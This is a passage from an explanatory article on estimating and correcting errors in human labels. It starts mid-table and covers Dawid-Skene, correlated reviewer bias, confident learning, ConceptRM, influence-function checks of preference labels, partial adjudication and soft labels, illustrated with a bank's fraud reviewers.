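| B and C, but not A | Fraud | 19% |
| Only B or only C | Genuine | 4% |
| Nobody | Genuine | 0.7% |

The bank can also use these probabilities to decide which payments to review again. A payment at 53% is close to a coin toss, while the ones at 98% and 0.7% are nearly settled.

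### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The bank doesn't normally know its reviewers' error rates, and measuring them directly takes a gold set. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, published in 1979, estimates them from the verdicts themselves. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine people's ratings of video clips, describes a procedure that would work like this at the bank:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each payment.
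2. Compare each reviewer's verdicts with those answers to estimate the reviewer's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out the most likely answer for each payment again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Most versions keep probabilities instead of firm answers in step 3. A payment with a 53% chance of fraud then counts as 0.53 of a fraud and 0.47 of a genuine payment when the algorithm returns to step 2. With p for a payment's current chance of fraud, the formula in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) amounts to:

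A's catch rate = (sum of p over the payments A called fraud) / (sum of p over all payments)

The algorithm also updates the overall share of fraud, which is the average of p.

In the example, the first round underrates A. It estimates that A catches 81% of frauds and that B and C each catch 76%, because each reviewer's own vote helped form the majority that serves as the answer key. The payment that only A called fraud therefore gets a 20% chance of fraud at first. That rises to 27% after the second round and 30% after the third. With enough payments, the estimate keeps moving towards the correct 53%.

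The algorithm needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers who each say fraud or genuine supply only three independent figures: how often both say fraud, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The algorithm has to estimate five numbers: the share of fraud and two error rates for each reviewer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the answers of only two language models, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

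The basic algorithm also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at spotting every fraud. An extension called GLAD allows for difficult cases:

chance of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an ease of 1, but 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. A wrong verdict on a hard case therefore counts less against the reviewer.

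### When reviewers share a bias

Dawid-Skene assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that B and C learned the job from the same manager and always give the same verdict. Their error rates are unchanged, but their two votes carry only as much information as one. If A alone says fraud, the true chance of fraud is 69%, but the earlier formula still gives 53% because it counts B and C's shared verdict as two independent ones.

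The damage is greater when the algorithm has to estimate the error rates. B and C outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, so the provisional answers always match theirs. The algorithm therefore gives B and C perfect scores and estimates that A, the best reviewer, catches only 41% of frauds. Further rounds don't change these estimates. Out of 1,000 payments with 200 frauds, the algorithm would label 280 as fraud, including 160 genuine payments, and miss 80 frauds.

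Few real reviewers agree this completely, but weaker correlations between their errors can also bias estimates made from their labels. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated pairs of reviewers who tended to mislabel the same hard cases. They used several kinds of uncorrected label, including the reviewers' combined vote, to estimate an effect whose true size was 1. The estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

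Reviewers' errors can also become correlated when they see the same machine suggestion. *SURF* (2020) applies Dawid-Skene to users' feedback on a working classifier and treats the classifier as one more user. This works well if people judge without seeing the classifier's answers. At the bank, where reviewers see the score first, the model and a reviewer who defers to it would behave much like B and C. Comparing the results with an independently labeled gold set would reveal the problem.

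### Inferring consistency from one verdict per case

Most review queues collect only one verdict per case, which leaves nothing to vote on. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, look for agreement across similar cases instead:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded details. Keep the cases where it predicts one decision with at least 95% probability. If its probabilities are well calibrated, experts really do make that decision in at least 95% of such cases.
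2. Check that the prediction doesn't depend on one or two experts. A single night-shift worker may have handled nearly all the calls of some kind, and that person's habit would look like a consensus.
3. Use the experts' decision as the label for cases that pass both tests. For all other cases, use the observed outcome.

The second step relies on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if some of its training data counted slightly more. Here, the calculation increases the weight of one expert's cases and measures the effect on a prediction:

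influence of an expert = (change in the prediction / change in the weight) / number of cases the expert judged

The software calculates this from the trained model's gradients (how its errors respond to small changes in its settings), so it doesn't have to retrain the model for each expert. A case passes if no expert noticeably influences it. It can also pass if the influence is spread over several experts and most of it supports the predicted decision.

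The method supports no conclusion about the cases that fail, because experts may disagree about them or the model may be bad at predicting what experts do. A decision that depended on something missing from the database, such as fear in a caller's voice, will usually be hard to predict and so fail the first test.

### Child welfare calls

The researchers wanted to add experts' decisions to the labels because the recorded outcome was too narrow. The Allegheny County hotline tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Many at-risk children need some other kind of help, and a model trained only on removals can give their calls low scores.

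The data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a tool. The researchers trained models on removals, on the call workers' decisions and on the combined labels. They then tested the models on two outcomes not used in training: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation, and whether the family was offered services.

The model trained on removals did poorly at predicting substantiated cases and services. The model trained on workers' decisions predicted these much better but was far worse at predicting removals. Training on combined labels kept most of both benefits, with considerably better precision on substantiated cases and services than the removal model and little change on removals. But the researchers could check only the calls workers had chosen to investigate. Investigators also decide what counts as substantiated, so the test would miss any mistaken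 belief they share with call workers.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tested an earlier version of the idea by filling in missing outcomes for calls that workers almost always declined to investigate. Overall performance on the real data didn't change, probably because few calls were that clear-cut.

### When consistent experts are wrong

All of this assumes that experts who agree are right, and historical decisions alone can't show whether they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this assumption with real emergency patients' vital signs and the simulated decisions of 20 experts. When the experts' consistent decisions were mostly correct, combined labels raised AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.86. When half the experts turned away every woman, the method still did slightly better than outcomes alone, because the other half disagreed. When all 20 turned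 away every woman, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

The researchers suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the worst simulation, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where the method held up. A large shift could also mean that the old labels were unfair, so somebody who knows the field has to interpret it. On the real calls, 50% of high-scoring calls involved a Black child with combined labels, compared with 49% with removals alone. This small difference doesn't show that either set of labels was fair.

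### Confident learning and co-teaching

Label cleaning also works with one verdict per case. It looks for labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data.

Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so no label influences its own score. It then averages the fraud scores of payments labeled as fraud. If that average is 0.7, any payment labeled genuine that scores above 0.7 may be mislabeled. A matching threshold for genuine payments identifies doubtful fraud labels. Because each threshold is the model's average score for that class, the method can still work when the model generally scores fraud too low. The number of doubtful labels of each kind also gives an estimate of how often reviewers mistake fraud for genuine payments and the reverse.

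This needs a lot of data. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) describes an alternative for software testing, where a person may label only about 20 examples. For each label, the software trains 20 slightly different models without it and counts how many disagree with it. If more than 15 do, the software marks the label as suspect. It then uses a model trained on the remaining labels to help decide which suspect labels to send back to the person. For most of the 552 faulty programs in the test, the method found more than 67% of the wrong labels. But the person was simulated and always answered correctly the second time, which a reviewer with a mistaken standard would not do.

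Co-teaching filters out probable labeling errors during training. From each small batch of examples, two networks each select the ones whose labels they already predict well and pass them to the other network to learn from. A network that trained on its own selections would keep choosing examples that fit its existing mistakes. The method works because networks tend to learn general patterns before individual errors, and it needs the two networks to differ.

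None of these methods can be expected to find errors that follow a pattern, such as South's habit of dismissing large payments to one airline, because the models learn to reproduce the pattern. An unusual but correct label can look wrong because the models have not learned to predict it. Automatically deleting suspect examples could therefore remove the only examples of a new kind of fraud, while sending them back to a reviewer takes more work but keeps them.

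### ConceptRM and feedback on code review

Co-teaching relies on differences between models, but fine-tuned models start out almost identical. Yu and colleagues designed ConceptRM, published in February 2026, to create those differences by varying the data. They tested it at an internet company where a language model comments on programmers' code changes. Programmers accept, reject or ignore each comment. The company wants a filter that blocks bad comments, but programmers may ignore good ones when a deadline is close.

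ConceptRM cleans this feedback in four steps:

1. It builds six training sets. All of them use rejected comments as bad examples. Their good examples are accepted comments mixed with ignored ones, which make up 0% of the good examples in the first set and 50% in the last.
2. It trains a model on each set. The more ignored comments a model has learned to treat as good, the more reluctant it is to call anything bad.
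3. It tries combinations of these models on 100 comments that experienced engineers have labeled. It chooses the combination with the highest ratio of bad comments blocked to good comments blocked, provided that it blocks at least 40% of the bad ones.
4. The chosen models relabel the full collection of about 75,000 comments, and a final filter learns from the new labels.

In the stricter version, a comment counts as bad only if all the chosen models agree. The table gives that version's results on 1,000 new comments from the company, half of them good:

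| Labels used for training | Bad comments blocked | Good comments blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feedback | 73.0% | 34.8% | 2.1 |
| Cleaned with 100 expert labels | 50.8% | 15.8% | 3.2 |
| Cleaned with 1,000 expert labels | 48.2% | 13.0% | 3.7 |

With 100 expert labels, the filter blocked fewer than half as many good comments. Using 1,000 expert labels improved it modestly further. The paper's headline gain of 53% compares the ratio in the bottom row with that of the best language model not trained on the feedback. With 100 labels, the gain was 33%.

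The filter trained on cleaned feedback also let through many more bad comments. It handled 675 of the 1,000 test comments correctly, compared with 691 for the filter trained on raw feedback. Yu and colleagues argue that blocking a good comment is much worse than showing a bad one, because a good comment may point to a serious defect. If so, the trade is worthwhile. But making the raw-feedback filter more cautious would also have led it to block fewer comments, both good and bad. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from cleaner labels rather than caution alone.

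The relabeling is another reason for care, because it kept 96% of acceptances but turned 70% of rejections into good examples. Some programmers surely reject comments too quickly, but 70% is a lot to attribute to noise. The third step rewards caution, so the method may also have replaced the programmers' standard with a more lenient one. The bank should have someone recheck a sample of the reversals before it lets software overturn that many of its reviewers' verdicts.

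### Finding doubtful preference labels

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better and record their choices as preference labels. A reward model learns from these labels to score answers, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. People often prefer longer or more flattering answers even when those answers are no more helpful.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a small set of trusted examples to look for such labels. For each training label, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight would change the reward model's error on the trusted set. If the error would rise, the label is suspect.

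They tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic, using trusted examples in which the better answer was also short. People then checked the 100 most suspect labels and 100 random ones:

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A reviewer who checks the suspect list would find errors 3.6 times as fast as one who checks labels at random. Deleting the whole list would be a mistake, because more than a third of its labels were correct.

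The trusted set can be small, but it has to match the data being checked. In tests with deliberately flipped labels, about 50 trusted examples were enough to find labels that favoured long answers. The AUROC was 0.80 when the full trusted set came from the same dataset and 0.62 when the trusted set came from a different one.

Influence functions might also help a reviewer learn another person's standard. In a simulation, an expert and a non-expert gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and length. The non-expert adjusted its weights after seeing which labels had helped or harmed the model on the expert's examples, and agreement between the two rose by 15.8%. Real reviewers can't adjust their judgment by formula, so the simulation shows only that influence scores contain useful information. The choice of expert also determines which labels look wrong.

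### Partial adjudication

Sometimes the bank needs an accurate total more than accurate individual labels, for example to learn whether fraud is more common among new customers. Chew and Williams designed their July 2026 estimator for such questions. It uses machine scores for every case, ordinary reviewers' verdicts on a random sample, and an adjudicator's decisions on a random part of that sample. The chance of adjudication can be higher when reviewers disagree, as long as the team knows that chance.

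A model first learns to predict the adjudicator's answer from the machine score, the recorded details and the reviewers' verdicts. Let m be its prediction and ρ the chance that a case goes to adjudication. The label for an adjudicated case is

m + (adjudicated answer − m) / ρ

and the label for any other reviewed case is just m. Suppose m is 0.6, ρ is 0.5 and the payment is a fraud. If the adjudicator sees it, its label is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.5 = 1.4. If not, its label is 0.6. The average of the two is 1, which is the correct answer. A second correction of the same form then extends the result from the reviewed sample to all payments.

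A label of 1.4 makes sense only as part of an average, and Chew and Williams did not test the method for cleaning training labels. The method does let a team use verdicts that nobody adjudicated. Compared with using adjudicated cases alone, it reduced the typical error by 17% in an easy simulation and 10% in a more realistic one. It reduced the error by 15% on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks. In a hard simulation with a weak machine score, unreliable reviewers and little adjudication, it barely reduced the error, but the estimates remained unbiased.

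The method treats the adjudicator as correct and reproduces any bias the adjudicator has. The adjudicator must also review some cases on which the reviewers agree, since both may have made the same mistake. At the bank, the adjudicator could review half of the disputed payments and a random 5% of the others, and the software would record each payment's probability of being selected.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

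Dawid-Skene and its successors treat disagreement as a sign that a reviewer is unreliable. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a shift towards treating disagreement as information. For example, reviewers can disagree about whether a joke is sexist without any of them making a mistake.

One approach is to train on the spread of verdicts, called a soft label, instead of the usual hard label. If two of three people call a comment sexist, the target becomes 0.67 instead of 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the spread estimates the range of human opinion better than any one vote does. With only three people the estimate is still rough, since three people chosen at random would agree a quarter of the time on a comment that divides the public evenly.

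A soft label does not record who disagreed. A target of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that one group was certain of one answer and another group was certain of the opposite. The target also depends on which reviewers judged the case, just as North's share of the labels changed the bank's scores.

Models of individual reviewers keep that information. The usual design has one shared network with a separate output for each person, so it can predict that one reviewer would object to a comment and another would not. Jury learning predicts how each person on an explicitly chosen panel would vote, and the predicted votes determine the answer. A platform could require that half of the panel come from the community a post discusses, even if that community supplied only a tenth of the labels. *Beyond Consensus* also describes NUTMEG, which estimates each person's competence, as Dawid-Skene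 does, but infers a separate answer for each demographic group.

### How these models compare

Recent results favour soft labels for contested cases, with some drawbacks. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments that leave something unstated. People disagreed most about the implicit examples, which a majority vote usually labelled as containing no such argument. Recall on these examples rose from 0.61 to 0.71 with soft labels, but the two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

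*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) compared models trained on majority labels, soft labels and individual verdicts, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The models had similar overall scores. Training on soft labels brought the model's predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Soft labels could therefore make a model match reviewers less well overall on a platform where most posts are clear-cut.

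Neither soft labels nor individual modelling reliably identified which comments were contested. This is a serious limitation for a review loop, because one of the main reasons to model disagreement is to send contested cases to people. However, each dialect had only three annotators, so the models had little data on how opinions vary.

The choice of test also affects which model looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which the team that came first when scored against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the spread of labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, that scored predictions of the spread separately from predictions of individuals' answers. At least two teams predicted individuals' answers first, then added them up to get the spread. Predicting individuals'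 answers requires a record of who gave each one.

### Choosing a method for each kind of disagreement

Dawid-Skene is best suited to slips, provided that at least three people judge the same cases and their mistakes are mostly unrelated. If each case has only one verdict, confident learning or influence functions can list labels for someone to recheck. The case for training on the spread of verdicts is weak here, because a misclick doesn't reflect the reviewer's opinion.

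When reviewers apply different standards, the bank should choose one before any calculation. Suppose two reviewers from North label a set of borderline payments fraud and three from South label the same payments genuine. Dawid-Skene would tend to adopt South's labels and record North's reviewers as prone to false alarms. If North added two more reviewers, the result would tend to reverse. Once the bank has chosen a standard, adjudicators should apply it to a gold set, and the bank should estimate every reviewer's error rates against that set. If it wants to keep both standards, it can instead model the reviewers or offices separately.

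When reviewers disagree because their values differ, the training data should keep each verdict and record who gave it. Soft labels are a reasonable substitute when the panel already represents the people whose views should count, but if 60% of a panel would take a post down, the platform still has to decide whether 60% is enough. Jury learning makes the choice of panel visible, and the people responsible for the policy should make that choice rather than leave it to whoever was on shift.
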